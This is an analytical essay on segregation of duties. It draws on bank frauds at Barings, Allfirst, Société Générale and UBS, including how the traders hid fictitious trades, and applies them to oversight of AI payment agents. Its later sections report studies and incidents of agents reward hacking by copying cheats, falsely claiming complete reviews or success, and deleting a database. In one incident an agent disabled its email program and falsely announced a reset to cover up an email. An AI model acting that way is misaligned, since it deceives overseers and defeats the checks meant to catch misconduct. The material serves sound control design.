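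Jones and the subsidiary's managing director, James Bax, told the inquiry that they hadn't felt responsible for Leeson's operations. Bax thought Leeson answered to London, while two senior traders, one in London and one in Tokyo, each thought the other was supervising him day to day. A disciplinary tribunal for accountants later ordered Jones to pay £5,000 in costs. It held that, as a director, he was ultimately responsible for the company's internal controls, according to Accountancy Age's *JDS reprimands Barings' FD* (2002).

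#### How much the two jobs mattered

Maitland Chambers summarises a case in which the failed subsidiary sued its former auditors, Deloitte & Touche, for missing the fraud in 1992 and 1993. The judge held that it was usual for one person to run both the front and back offices at a small Singapore broker, and that this had raised the risk of unauthorised trading only slightly. In 1994, another firm, Coopers & Lybrand in Singapore, audited the subsidiary and described its controls as satisfactory, which Clarke found hard to reconcile with Leeson's two jobs.

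The judge was probably right that most people who run both the front and back offices of a small broker are honest. Combining the jobs matters more when someone is dishonest, because it affects how long they can continue. The judge also found the subsidiary at fault for not supervising Leeson's settlements department and not training or supervising the back-office staff. Partly for such reasons, he cut the damages by 50% for the earliest losses and 80% for the latest. A small office can perhaps manage without separating the jobs if an outside manager checks the work closely. By 1994, no outside manager was doing this for Leeson's office, although it was supporting a large part of the group's reported profits.

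### Three offices and one boss at Allfirst

Allfirst was a Baltimore bank owned by Allied Irish Banks (AIB). John Rusnak traded currencies there from 1993 and hid his losses behind options that didn't exist. After he was caught, AIB had the law firm Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz and the consultancy Promontory Financial Group investigate. They published their findings in the *Report to the Boards of Allied Irish Banks* (2002), often known as the Ludwig report, but called them preliminary because they had only 30 days and Rusnak refused to speak to them.

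Unlike Leeson, Rusnak had no authority over the people who processed his trades. Allfirst's treasury had separate front, middle and back offices, each run by a different senior vice president. On an organisation chart, this would have satisfied the recommendation Barings' auditors had made eight years earlier.

All three vice presidents reported to the treasurer, David Cronin, who was therefore responsible both for making trading profitable and for controlling it. The investigators noted that many other banks didn't combine these responsibilities. Even an honest boss in that position can weaken a check. If a back-office manager complains that a trader is slow to produce paperwork, and the trader's manager complains that the back office is obstructing a profitable business, the same person has to choose between them.

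Some people at Allfirst saw the risk. In March 2001, the executive in charge of risk assessment wrote notes for a conversation with the chairman, which may not have taken place. In the notes, he asked whether the middle office should report to him instead, because the head of the front office, Bob Ray, had so much influence over it. Ray had also led the search that brought Rusnak to the bank.

Responsibility for supervising Cronin was also unclear. AIB had sent him to Baltimore in 1989 to monitor the treasury, but Allfirst set his salary and bonus. Allfirst's executives had doubts about his performance and several times considered changing whom he reported to. The chief executive held back because she thought AIB would be displeased. AIB was reassured by having its own man there.

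The separation also broke down in the daily work. The back office didn't try to confirm Rusnak's bogus options with the Asian banks that had supposedly traded them, so it was processing his description of the trades without independent evidence that they existed.

The middle and back offices also failed to get exchange rates from an independent source. A trader who can influence the rate can hide a loss in the valuation, even when the risk officer is honest and reports to a different vice president. This kind of dependence on the trader is easy to overlook because it doesn't appear in anyone's job description.

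Another currency trader sat next to Rusnak on a very small trading floor, and the investigators counted that trader's failure to notice or report his activity among the missed opportunities to detect it. From June 2001, Rusnak was also that trader's supervisor.

The investigators described Rusnak as unusually clever and devious, and found that he kept getting around changes in the control procedures. He might have defeated a stronger treasury too. But asking the other bank whether a trade exists and looking up an exchange rate are routine jobs in a trading business, and he would have found it much harder to fake the answers to both.

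### Kerviel's assistant at Société Générale

After Barings, banks set up middle offices to control traders more directly, according to the École de Paris du management, a French management forum. Société Générale had one, where a trading assistant worked specifically on Jérôme Kerviel's trades. The assistant belonged to the operations division, which was independent of the front office, so he didn't report to Kerviel or Kerviel's managers. His job was to record trades and carry out the first checks on Kerviel's earnings and positions.

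Société Générale's internal inspectors reported in *Mission Green* (2008) that Kerviel's assistant had entered almost 15% of the fictitious trades. He had also entered provisions, which are adjustments to the value that the trading system calculates. Provisions were normally no more than a few hundred thousand euros, but in 2007 and January 2008 he entered seven of more than €50 million each, including one of €1.5 billion, without getting a valid explanation for them.

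Those seven entries carried the assistant's identification number. Someone reading only the records would have seen a member of the operations division making adjustments, which was part of his job, and might have taken them for the work of a control department. To identify the trader who benefited, the reader would have had to ask whose positions the adjustments affected.

The assistant also answered questions on Kerviel's behalf. In July 2007, colleagues in the middle office asked him about a mismatch between the front office's figures and the accounts. He asked Kerviel and passed on his explanation unchanged. The inspectors thought such answers had made Kerviel's false explanations more believable, since they seemed to come from someone independent of the trading desk.

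It isn't clear from this whether the assistant knew about the fraud, since an assistant who trusts a trader might well repeat what the trader tells him. The inspectors found stronger evidence in an email the assistant sent Kerviel on 31 December 2007, whose subject line gave a value of €1,464,129,513. They had calculated Kerviel's hidden earnings at that date as €1,487 million, and believed that nobody could have arrived at the figure in the email without knowing about the fictitious trades. They called this and the other evidence "indications of internal collusion", but they couldn't question the assistant because a criminal investigation was under way, and they left the matter to the courts. Kerviel was the only defendant at the trial, and a Paris court convicted him in 2010. No criminal court found that the assistant had colluded.

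The bank's check failed whether or not the assistant knew. Either Kerviel had recruited his checker, or the checker was relying on him for both the entries and the explanations. The assistant's separate reporting line made little difference because most of his daily work came from the trader he was supposed to check.

An AI agent can easily end up in the same position. It makes entries at an employee's request, under its own account name. If a colleague asks the agent about a payment, its answer may draw on whatever the employee typed, and the colleague might reasonably mistake the answer for a second opinion.

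### One person in charge of every agent

Suppose the manager with the £5,000 limit also sets up the department's software. One agent pays suppliers, another reviews each payment before it goes out, and a log records what both do. The manager writes the instructions for both agents and has administrator rights over the log. A diagram would have separate boxes for paying, reviewing and recording, much like the three offices at Allfirst.

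In practice, the manager is in Leeson's position because it can control the instructions and documents that the reviewing agent works from. If the manager says that a director has already approved payments to a certain contractor, the reviewer has no obvious reason to object to a payment of £40,000. The manager could also leave out the register of limits. The payment could go through without either agent malfunctioning, and the log would contain a genuine approval from the reviewer.

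Nadella proposes that no single model should control both what a system does and the evidence used to judge it. That rule wouldn't prevent this, because the manager's system uses two agents, which could even run on models from different companies. Duties are segregated only if they are divided among the people who can change the agents' instructions, permissions and records. One useful test is to list, for each part of the system, everyone who could alter it without another person's agreement. If the same name is on every list, the reviewing agent provides no check on that person, however good it is at catching other people's mistakes.

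Administrator rights are especially easy to miss because they often belong to someone outside the process. At Barings, a consultant who was neither a trader nor a settlements clerk could remove account 88888 from the reports to London, and he did so after a single request from Leeson.

### One agent with several people's permissions

A company may also undo its segregation of duties without meaning to. Say four people used to handle its supplier payments. One entered new suppliers' bank details, another approved invoices, a third released the money and the fourth compared the ledger with the bank statement. The company wants an agent to do the whole job, so it gives the agent access to the supplier list, the approval screen, the payment system and the ledger. Each permission is reasonable, because the agent can't finish the job without it.

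An employee who wanted to pay a false supplier would previously have had to deceive or recruit several colleagues, but may now need only to instruct the agent. One account holds the permissions that were divided among four people, and everyone who can instruct the agent can potentially use all of them. This is worse than the £50,000 payment limit in the earlier example, because the agent can also approve the payment and explain away the break that would have revealed it.

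A company that reviews access rights one employee at a time could miss the problem, because no employee has gained a new permission and the agent may not be on the list of employees. Even a reviewer who finds that the agent's account has four permissions no single clerk should have might conclude that the rule was meant for people, since an agent has no reason to steal, and overlook that the person giving it instructions might have one.

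How much separation of duties a company loses by handing these four jobs to an agent depends on how much it had before. A firm where one bookkeeper did all four loses little. The judge in the Barings case thought that small brokers commonly had one person running both the front and back offices. A company that divided the jobs among four clerks loses a great deal, and it may also have removed the people who would have noticed something strange about a supplier that no written rule covers.

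### Two agents built on the same model

A more careful company might give the payment and the review to separate agents, with different permissions and different people in charge. But if both agents run on the same language model, they may make the same mistakes.

The chance that an improper request gets past both agents is the chance that the first accepts it, multiplied by the chance that the second accepts a request the first has already accepted. Suppose that each agent, tested alone, accepts 5% of improper requests. Out of 1,000 improper requests, the first agent would accept 50. If the agents' mistakes are unrelated, the second would accept 5% of those 50, or two to three requests. If the second instead accepts 80% of the requests the first wrongly accepted, 40 get through. Testing each agent separately would not reveal this difference, because each would score the same in both cases.

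These numbers are an illustration, and the real overlap would depend on the model, the instructions and the documents each agent sees. Two agents with the same model can behave quite differently if one has the contract and the register of limits and the other has only a request. Agents built on different models can still make the same mistake if they rely on the same false invoice. Allfirst's middle office had its own staff, but that didn't help because its exchange rates weren't independent.

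Any weaknesses that a paying agent and a reviewer built on the same model share matter more when an employee is dishonest. Honest mistakes occur more or less at random, but a dishonest employee can look for wording that exploits those weaknesses. Someone who finds wording that the paying agent accepts has good reason to try it on the reviewer, and may be able to practise in advance. Two clerks who took the same training course might also miss the same trick, but a person can't usually rehearse a lie on an exact copy of the clerk who will hear it.

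Ying and colleagues found that harmful compliance increased when some models worked in pairs, which is a further reason for caution. The second copy was a worker, not a reviewer, so this isn't direct evidence about checking, but it does show that adding another copy doesn't always make a system more careful.

### Cheating among agents that share a record

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) comes closer to the question of whether agents can check one another. It reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running on OpenAI models. The agents worked on programming problems in which one of the automatic tests was faulty. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. An agent could also cheat by writing code specially to pass the faulty test, which its instructions forbade.

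Agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of each member's code, which labelled work that passed the tests as accepted. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Some agents cheated even without an example to copy. Of 68 single agents told that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams that had an empty record and were not told this.

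Some of this probably happened because the record contained working code that solved the agent's problem. But the label also mattered. When Vaid added a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In both cases the agents had clear instructions not to cheat, and most still did.

One experiment added an AI reviewer that read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Yet 59 of the 172 workers cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, nearly always one labelled "rejected", so catching a cheat didn't stop it from spreading to workers that could see it.

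Warnings from honest agents helped more, but only if they came before the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat in the record was unlabelled, but 82% did when it was labelled "accepted". In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the work of six others, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the difference shrank to 39% against 32%. Results also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than one of OpenAI's, so it would be rash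 to assume that any one company's agents are immune.

All the tasks involved programming, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. If agents that make payments behave similarly, a dishonest manager could benefit in a way that has no close parallel at Barings. Suppose the payment system accepts the £40,000 because the agent's own limit is £50,000, and other agents can read the log of accepted payments. Some of them might start to treat large payments as normal. An investigator would then find several payments over the limit, most of which nobody had asked for, and the manager's payment would be harder to pick out.

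Vaid's reviewer also had an easier task than a reviewer of payments would, because it could see the code and had an explicit rule against the cheat. In the payment example, the reviewer would have to compare £40,000 with a limit that may be in another department's files. Vaid measured whether workers copied a cheat, but not whether reviewers became more lenient after seeing cheats that the system had accepted. The second question matters because a company may well give its reviewing agent a history of approved payments as a guide to what is normal.

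## Records that the person being checked can write

Human reviewers and reviewing agents that learn what is normal from past payments both depend on whoever can write the payment history. A record is reliable evidence against someone only if that person could not have written, altered or cancelled it alone. People sometimes incriminate themselves in their own records, as Kerviel's assistant may have done in his email about the hidden earnings, but a company can't rely on that when designing its checks.

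Leeson could falsify the entries in account 88888 because he ran the office that kept them. Jérôme Kerviel at Société Générale and Kweku Adoboli at UBS worked in banks with separate back offices, but both still entered many fictitious trades in their banks' systems, largely using the access that any trader had.

### Kerviel's false entries

Kerviel's desk was allowed a net position, meaning purchases minus sales, of up to €125 million. By the end of June 2007, he had bet €28 billion on a fall in share indices, and in January 2008 he bet €49 billion on a rise. These trades were real, and he hid them with false entries. Société Générale's inspectors counted 947 fictitious trades that offset real positions, 115 pairs of fictitious trades that hid profits or losses he had already made, and nine false provisions.

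If a trader buys €1 billion of futures and also enters an invented offsetting sale of €1 billion, the system calculates a net position of zero. When the real futures gain value, the invented sale loses the same amount, so the reports show no profit either. Kerviel's manager checked that the desk's net position stayed within its limit, and the inspectors found his checks satisfactory. But the calculation included the fictitious trades, so the figure the manager checked depended partly on what Kerviel had entered.

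Once Kerviel closed a real position, its profit or loss was final, and he needed another way to hide it. He would enter a purchase and a sale of the same number of shares at different prices. On 1 March 2007, for example, he recorded buying 2,266,500 shares in the solar company Solarworld at €63 and selling the same number at €53:

2,266,500 × (€53 − €63) = −€22,665,000

The two trades left him with no shares, so they did not change the desk's net position, but they created a fictitious loss of about €22.7 million, enough to cancel out a real profit of that size.

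It may seem odd for a trader to hide a profit, but a very large one would have led people to ask how he had made it. The inspectors' figures for one of his portfolios in early 2007 show how closely he matched the false results to the real ones:

| Month | Result without the fictitious trades | Effect of the fictitious trades | Result in the bank's system |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | −€15.7 million | +€16.3 million | +€0.6 million |
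| February | +€45.0 million | −€44.0 million | +€1.0 million |
| March | −€27.8 million | +€29.3 million | +€1.4 million |

Anyone looking only at the last column would have seen a small, steadily growing business.

The provisions were a cruder adjustment, since a negative provision of €500 million removed €500 million of profit. The bank meant only trading assistants to enter provisions, but the software let traders enter them too. Staff checked provisions at the end of the month, and Kerviel had his cancelled before the check. One of about €528 million lasted from 8 to 9 November 2007. The inspectors couldn't match six of the nine exactly to his hidden earnings on the day, but they thought those six were very likely false because ordinary provisions were much smaller.

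### How the false trades avoided confirmation

Since a request for confirmation would have exposed an invented trade, Kerviel chose kinds of trade that the bank confirmed late or not at all, and cancelled them before anyone asked. He then replaced them with new ones. The inspectors' list of the 947 offsetting trades gives an idea of how he did it:

| Other party named in the entry | Number of trades |
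|---|---|
| None, because the field was blank | 358 |
| "Pending" | 331 |
| Another part of Société Générale's group | 202 |
| "Echu po", a label for products that had matured or changed terms | 54 |
| An outside bank | 2 |

"Pending" and "echu po" were placeholders with honest uses. A trader might enter "pending" while waiting for colleagues to add a new client to the database. The trading system included trades with a placeholder when it calculated risk, but those trades didn't pass into the back office's systems or the accounts, so the back office had nothing to confirm. The middle office did eventually ask about the difference between the systems, and Kerviel cancelled the trades when it asked, if not before.

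Most of the internal trades were with ClickOptions, a wholly owned subsidiary of Société Générale. The bank didn't confirm trades within its own group, and it compared its positions with the subsidiary's only once a month. Kerviel could cancel a trade before or during the comparison.

Kerviel also gave false trades settlement dates well in the future. Banks customarily wait until a few days before settlement to confirm such trades, which is reasonable for honest ones because no money moves in the meantime. A false trade could therefore reduce his apparent risk for weeks before anyone contacted the other party. He varied these methods so that he seldom had to answer the same member of the control staff twice.

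The inspectors listed several checks that the bank didn't have and that would probably have exposed him:

- a review of cancelled or modified trades
- a review of trades with deferred start dates
- a review of trades with placeholder counterparties
- a check on positions with a very large face value
- a check, during the month, on adjustments such as provisions

A review of cancelled trades would have been especially useful because cancelling a trade didn't erase it. The inspectors compiled their list partly from the cancelled trades still in the bank's system. They warned that the list might be incomplete and that some of the 358 trades without a named counterparty could be mistakes, but 358 was far more than they would expect from mistakes alone. The front-office database contained every trade made during the day, and the inspectors thought Kerviel's manager would have detected the fraud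 if he had consulted it regularly.

The bank also had a record that Kerviel couldn't write. FIMAT, its brokerage subsidiary, required a deposit as security for each futures contract, and one FIMAT account covered only Kerviel's main trading book. From April 2007, that account generated about a quarter of the net deposits that the whole equity derivatives division owed FIMAT in Frankfurt, and up to 60% in early November. FIMAT's daily statement listed each account's figures, but the staff who received it had to cover the total and didn't know that this account was Kerviel's alone.

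### Adoboli's false entries at UBS

Adoboli worked in London on a desk that traded exchange-traded funds (ETFs), investment funds whose shares trade on an exchange. His losses came mostly from betting on share-index futures. Shortly after the discovery, UBS (2011) said that fictitious ETF positions with later settlement dates had offset the futures in its systems, which hid that the futures broke the bank's risk limits.

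The Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator, fined UBS £29.7 million. Its *Final Notice* (2012) draws on an independent investigation that the FSA and the Swiss regulator had requested, and identifies three weaknesses in how the bank booked trades.

UBS let traders record an internal trade without naming the desk on the other side. If one desk buys a future from another, the second desk's books should contain a matching sale. But the system accepted the word "internal" in place of a desk's name and didn't create the matching entry. A trader could therefore enter one side of a trade, and it would reduce the apparent risk as if the other side existed.

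Adoboli also entered real trades late. His futures trades with outside parties went into the bank's settlement system, but took longer to appear in the system that calculated his risk and profit. The delay let him manipulate the reported profit and loss. For example, a trade that had already lost money wouldn't affect the day's result until somebody entered it in the second system. The bank was calculating his daily result from an incomplete record while its settlement system held an accurate one.

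UBS also had no automatic filter for trades that were unusually large or priced far from the market. Adoboli used false ETF trades at unrealistic prices and changed the prices of other trades. If he changed a price in the risk system, it stayed the same in the system that first captured the trade, so the two systems could show different prices for the same trade.

Adoboli also had a counterpart to Kerviel's provisions. The bank's product controllers, who checked traders' profits and losses, could suspend part of a result to allow for booking errors and delays, and they usually did so on the trader's word. In August 2011, Adoboli asked for suspensions worth $1.6 billion, and a junior controller neither challenged them properly nor told anyone more senior. According to the Swiss regulator, FINMA (2012), Adoboli also used a mechanism he called the "umbrella" to smooth profits and losses, much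 as Kerviel did with his fictitious trades.

A London court convicted Adoboli of two counts of fraud in November 2012 and acquitted him of four counts of false accounting. The description of his bookings therefore comes mainly from the regulators and the independent investigation, not from a conviction for making false entries.

#### A warning that UBS had acted on

Unlike Société Générale, UBS had checks on cancelled and amended trades, and it reviewed them in July 2008 because of the Kerviel case. The review found that reports of these trades weren't helping managers spot abnormal patterns. UBS then introduced a computer system to send supervisors alerts and trading reports. A follow-up review in December 2010 concluded that the system had made supervisors better at spotting such patterns.

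But the desk got a new supervisor in New York in April 2011, and the reports on cancelled, amended and late ETF trades kept going to the old one in London. The equivalent reports for futures didn't work until 26 August 2011, and after that the system sent them only to the traders on Adoboli's desk, whose trades they were meant to check. According to FINMA, UBS also failed to produce an important control report for several months without anyone noticing.

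In October 2011, UBS (2011) disclosed that the problems had begun before the new supervisor took over. At the end of December 2010, the month of the reassuring follow-up review, the bank's equities business wasn't confirming trades that settled more than 15 days after the trade date. It also no longer had an effective check on whether such trades were valid when somebody cancelled, re-booked or amended them, and the checks on internal trades had stopped working effectively too. The investigators found that Adoboli had been using his methods of concealment, on a much smaller scale, since December 2008.

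At both banks, managers compared a limit with a total that combined real trades, which an outside party could confirm, and invented ones that nobody outside had confirmed. Late settlement dates and vague internal counterparties gave the traders time to cancel or replace the false trades. Both banks also accepted the traders' explanations for large adjustments to profit. Société Générale lacked the checks that might have caught this, while UBS had built some of them but hadn't noticed that they had stopped working. A company that copies UBS's list of controls would therefore need to test regularly that each report is produced and reaches someone other than the person it is about.

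### What an agent reports about its own work

When an AI agent finishes a job, it normally writes a closing summary. This is the easiest record to read, and often the only one a busy colleague will look at, but the person instructing the agent can easily influence it. For example, a manager who wants to pay a contractor £40,000 can ask the agent to describe the payment as routine maintenance.

The summary can be wrong even when nobody is trying to deceive anyone. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents running on twelve models to review collections of files, such as a software team's backlog or the code of a billing service. They compared each agent's final report with the automatic record of what it had opened. The test was lenient, because a file counted as covered if the agent had seen a single line found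 only in that file. The 1,140 runs ended as follows:

| What the agent did | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Saw something from every file | 32.1% |
| Missed files and admitted it | 13.3% |
| Missed files and didn't mention it | 18.7% |
| Missed files and claimed a complete review | 35.9% |

The prompts did not pressure the agents to lie, and the files were short enough for every model to handle. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. These were reviews of documents and code, so the rates may not apply to payments. But agents do review invoices and contracts, and a manager who wants a weak review could accept a confident summary without asking questions.

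An agent may also pass on a false report from another agent, such as a subagent it started to do part of a job. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying that its model Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". Kerviel's assistant did much the same when he passed the trader's explanation to the middle office unchanged.

Using an AI reviewer doesn't necessarily help if it reads the same summary. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) describes "false success", in which an agent claims to have completed a task but the state of the system contradicts it. On a set of tasks involving personal apps, false success accounted for 75.8% of the failures among agents that explicitly announced when they had finished. Language models that judged the agents' work tended to treat a confident closing message or a long series of actions as evidence of success.

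#### Incidents outside benchmarks

False reports are common in ordinary use as well. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 20,574 sessions between developers and coding agents from September 2024 to April 2026. Developers objected to something the agent had done in 16,118 episodes, and in 22.58% of these the agent had misreported its own work. In some, the agent said that an upload, a test or a deployment had succeeded, and the next exchange showed that it hadn't. Objections became less frequent over the period, but the share involving false reports grew.

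The study could count only the false reports that a developer noticed and complained about in the conversation. Developers often notice quickly because they can run the code. A finance director who reads that an agent has checked all 300 invoices has no test that quick, so more false reports would probably go unnoticed in finance work.

In *Agents of Chaos*, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks using and attacking live agents, and in several cases the agents reported completing tasks that they hadn't. MIT Sloan ME's *When AI Agents Go Rogue in Real World Tests* describes one case, in which someone who wasn't the agent's owner asked it to keep a secret and delete a related email. The agent had no proper tool for deleting the email, so it disabled its own email program and wiped the program's settings. It then announced "Email account RESET completed", although the original mailbox was untouched.

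An investigator who relied on the agent's announcement would have thought the email was gone. Checking the mailbox would have shown that the email was still there, because the agent's actions hadn't changed the mailbox. The case also shows that a person with no authority over an agent may be able to get it to attempt a cover-up.

An agent's confession deserves the same caution as its claim of success. ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly* (2026), a collection of cases from the British accountancy body, includes a coding agent that took nine seconds to delete the database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. When the founder asked why, the agent replied that it had broken its own rules. The founder had watched the deletion, so nobody needed the confession to establish it. In other cases, a dishonest employee might present a similar reply as proof that the agent had acted alone,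 even though it is only more text from a model, answering a question the employee chose.

Some companies hope to oversee an agent by relying on its visible reasoning, the text it writes while working out what to do. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes this kind of oversight as becoming less reliable, because newer models can do more without writing their reasoning down and are better at controlling what the written reasoning reveals.

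### Logs, cancelled tasks and unconfirmed entries

A log of the agent's actions is better evidence than its summary, which is why Smyth and colleagues could use logs to catch inaccurate summaries. How much better depends on who can edit the log. Many of the sessions that Tang and colleagues studied came from a tool that saves conversations as plain text files in the developer's own project folder. The developer can read, change or delete these files like any others. Early versions of the tool didn't record which agent had done the work, so the agent is unknown in 9,114 of the 20,574 sessions.

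An agent that can edit files may also be able to change records. Tang and colleagues found a few cases of damage that was hard to reverse. In one, an agent deleted unsaved work and rewrote the history of a project's code, which developers use to see who changed what. Nobody in the study appears to have asked an agent to do this as a cover-up, but the same access would allow one.

A company can keep logs safely and still miss entries that somebody cancels or rewrites before a review. Suppose the manager has overspent by £40,000 and tells the agent to record a £40,000 refund due from the contractor next month. A budget report that counts expected refunds would look normal. If the finance department checks refunds only when they fall due, the manager could have the agent cancel this one before then and enter another. The refund would work much like Kerviel's deferred-date trades.

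The inspectors at Société Générale thought that managing so many false entries had probably been a major part of Kerviel's workload. An agent could do most of that work. Using one might also make the cancelled entries harder to notice, because agents often retry tasks or correct themselves, and a reviewer would have to find the deliberate cancellations among many innocent ones. UBS's experience suggests that a report listing every cancellation wouldn't be enough. A more useful report would pick out entries that improved someone's figures and were cancelled before anyone outside had confirmed them.

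The refund is also an entry that no outside party has confirmed. The same is true of a transfer between two departments, or an approval that one of the manager's agents sends to another. Any of these can be genuine, but if the manager controls both sides, agreement between them is no better evidence than a recorded trade between Société Générale and ClickOptions was before the monthly comparison. Somebody other than the manager would have to confirm the refund with the contractor, using contact details that the manager hadn't supplied.

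### Ranking the records by who can change them

The table below ranks an agent's records from easiest to hardest for the manager to falsify, assuming the manager can instruct the agent but has no administrator rights.

| Record | Who can write or change it alone | What it could show about a £40,000 payment |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's summary, answers and visible reasoning | Anyone who instructs the agent | A description of the payment, true or false |
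| Planned tasks and entries that no outsider has confirmed | Anyone who can have the agent enter or cancel them | What somebody wanted the accounts to contain |
| Log on the manager's computer | The manager, or the agent if it can edit the files | The request and the agent's steps |
| Company's central log | An administrator | The request, the steps and the login |
| Vendor's log of calls to the model | The vendor's staff | The model's inputs and outputs, and the customer's account |
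| Bank's own record | The bank's staff | The amount, date and payee |

The order of the table depends on who is under suspicion. If the manager is also the administrator, the company's central log belongs near the top with the agent's summary. If the suspect is an administrator who can't instruct the agent, the summary might be more trustworthy than the log. The contractor's records would normally be as reliable as the bank's, but not if the contractor is the manager's accomplice.

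The records that are hardest to change often reveal the least about who was responsible. The bank's record doesn't name the manager who requested the payment. That request appears in the logs, which more people can alter. An investigator therefore needs to start with the bank's record to establish what happened, then use the logs to trace the payment to a person. If the logs show a smaller payment than the bank's record, or none, somebody may have changed them.

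Preventing anyone from editing the logs would solve only part of the problem. If the manager falsely writes that a director has approved the payment, a tamper-resistant log will preserve the lie, just as Société Générale's system kept many of Kerviel's false trades after he cancelled them. The log would prove that the manager made the claim, but the investigator would still need to ask the director whether it was true.

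## Alerts that were raised and then closed

An alert is a notice from a system or a colleague that a record or an act looks wrong. Somebody usually gets one when two records disagree. Alerts can fail to stop a wrongdoer in four ways.

| Failure | Example from the banks |
|---|---|
| No alert exists | Société Générale had no check on cancelled trades |
| The alert reaches the wrong person | UBS sent reports on a desk's trades to its former supervisor |
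| Somebody closes the alert on the suspect's word | Staff at both banks accepted traders' explanations for breaks |
| Somebody deliberately suppresses the alert | Leeson had account 88888 removed from the reports to London |

The investigators at Société Générale and UBS found mainly the second and third failures. They found little deliberate suppression, but it is hard to prove. If Kerviel's assistant knew about the fraud, for example, some of the alerts he answered belong in the last row. Adding alerts helps only with the first failure and could make the third worse by leaving staff less time for each alert.

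### The 74 alerts about Kerviel

Société Générale's inspectors found 74 alerts about Kerviel between June 2006 and January 2008. They counted any email exchange in which control staff discussed an anomaly in his trades, so the total probably misses some phone calls. They linked 39 of the alerts directly to the fraud and 25 indirectly, and could not link the other 10. At the interim stage, Risk.net's *Kerviel acted alone, SG report finds* gave a total of 93, while Société Générale's *Progress report of the Special Committee* (2008) listed 75.

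| What staff were checking | Alerts | Why the alerts didn't expose Kerviel |
|---|---|---|
| Market risk limits | 25 | Staff blamed recurring recording problems and made sure the figure returned to normal |
| Front-office figures against the accounts | 13 | Nobody verified his explanations, even improbable ones |
| Trades stuck between the front- and back-office systems | 10 | Nobody verified his explanations or told a superior |
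| Large movements in the accounts | 7 | Staff only checked that internal data accounted for the balances |
| Details of new entries | 6 | Nobody verified his explanations or told a superior |
| Trades within the group | 5 | Staff accepted that somebody had entered the wrong counterparty |
| Other checks | 8 | One of these alerts did finally expose him |

The inspectors found that staff nearly always followed procedure, with only three exceptions. Although the inspectors worked for the bank, this finding is unflattering to it, because it means that the procedures allowed staff to close alerts without finding out what had caused them.

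Under the procedures, employees typically had to make two figures agree. When Kerviel cancelled or changed the trade behind a mismatch, the figures agreed and the employee's task was complete. No rule required employees to check his story or inform a manager, however large the sum. Comparisons with the subsidiary ClickOptions showed a gap in earnings of €7 million in January 2007, €242 million in May, and two gaps of €1.1 billion and €0.5 billion in June. The accounting staff asked the operations division to explain, as the procedure required, and did nothing more. In May, another employee noticed that a trade was due to mature on a Saturday. That trade also turned out to be fictitious.

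Managers didn't always act on the warnings they received. In April and May 2007, two of Kerviel's senior managers heard about anomalies that he had explained incoherently, and neither reacted. In July, one of them learned that Kerviel's main trading account had borrowed €500 million twice. The manager only asked Kerviel whether he needed to renew the loans, and Kerviel replied that he no longer did.

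A monthly spreadsheet showed what each trading account's deposits cost the bank, and the cost for Kerviel's account was abnormally high. The spreadsheet went only to an executive five levels above him, whom the inspectors considered too senior to analyse it in detail. The two managers directly above him, who could have understood it, didn't receive it.

### Forged emails and letters from an exchange

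When colleagues wanted proof, Kerviel sometimes forwarded them forged emails that appeared to come from people at other firms. He forwarded seven, most of which gave details of trades. Between May and July 2007, four went to the same operations employee, who had raised several of the alerts about mismatches in Kerviel's accounts.

The inspectors searched the bank's email archive and found no sign that Kerviel had received any of the seven forged emails, so a search of the archive would have exposed them all. Only four contained visible anomalies that a careful reader might have caught, such as a signature that differed from the sender's usual one.

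Eurex, a derivatives exchange, was harder for Kerviel to deceive because it had its own record of his trades. In November 2007, it sent the bank two letters about his activity. Among other things, it asked about the purchase of 6,000 futures contracts on the German DAX index, worth nearly €1.2 billion, within two hours. Kerviel's answers didn't fully address all of Eurex's questions. They also contradicted Eurex about whether he had been buying or selling, though Eurex was wrong on that point. The compliance department's only check was to send his explanations to his direct manager, who didn't react. In December, the bank offered Eurex a conference call, but Eurex didn't reply.

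The Paris prosecutor said that Kerviel had answered the bank's questions about the Eurex warning with a fake document (Clark, 2008, *Eurex warned Société Générale of suspect Kerviel trades in November*). None of the seven forged emails dates from November, so the prosecutor may have meant a different document.

FIMAT, the bank's brokerage subsidiary, also became suspicious in November and began investigating the rapid growth of a desk that Kerviel used. Its investigators suggested contacting Société Générale, but FIMAT's managers thought this premature. The investigation was still unfinished when the fraud came to light.

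### How the bank discovered the fraud

At the end of 2007, Kerviel was hiding about €1.5 billion of profit with eight fictitious forwards, which are private agreements to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. He had named ClickOptions, a company in the bank's group, as the other party, and the bank's daily risk reports left out trades within the group. On 2 January 2008, he arranged to replace ClickOptions with a small outside firm, and the reports began to count the forwards.

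On 7 January, the risk department's daily report showed so much exposure to the small firm that staff suspected an error. They passed the alert to a front-office support team. An employee there asked Kerviel to explain, and he replied that "this materializes the give up of puts made late" and promised to re-enter the trades. She later admitted that she hadn't understood his explanation. A colleague asked him twice on 9 January to fix the problem, and that evening he cancelled the forwards. The alert was gone from the next day's report. The support team told the risk department that the trades had been corrected, without saying what had been wrong, and the risk department considered the matter closed.

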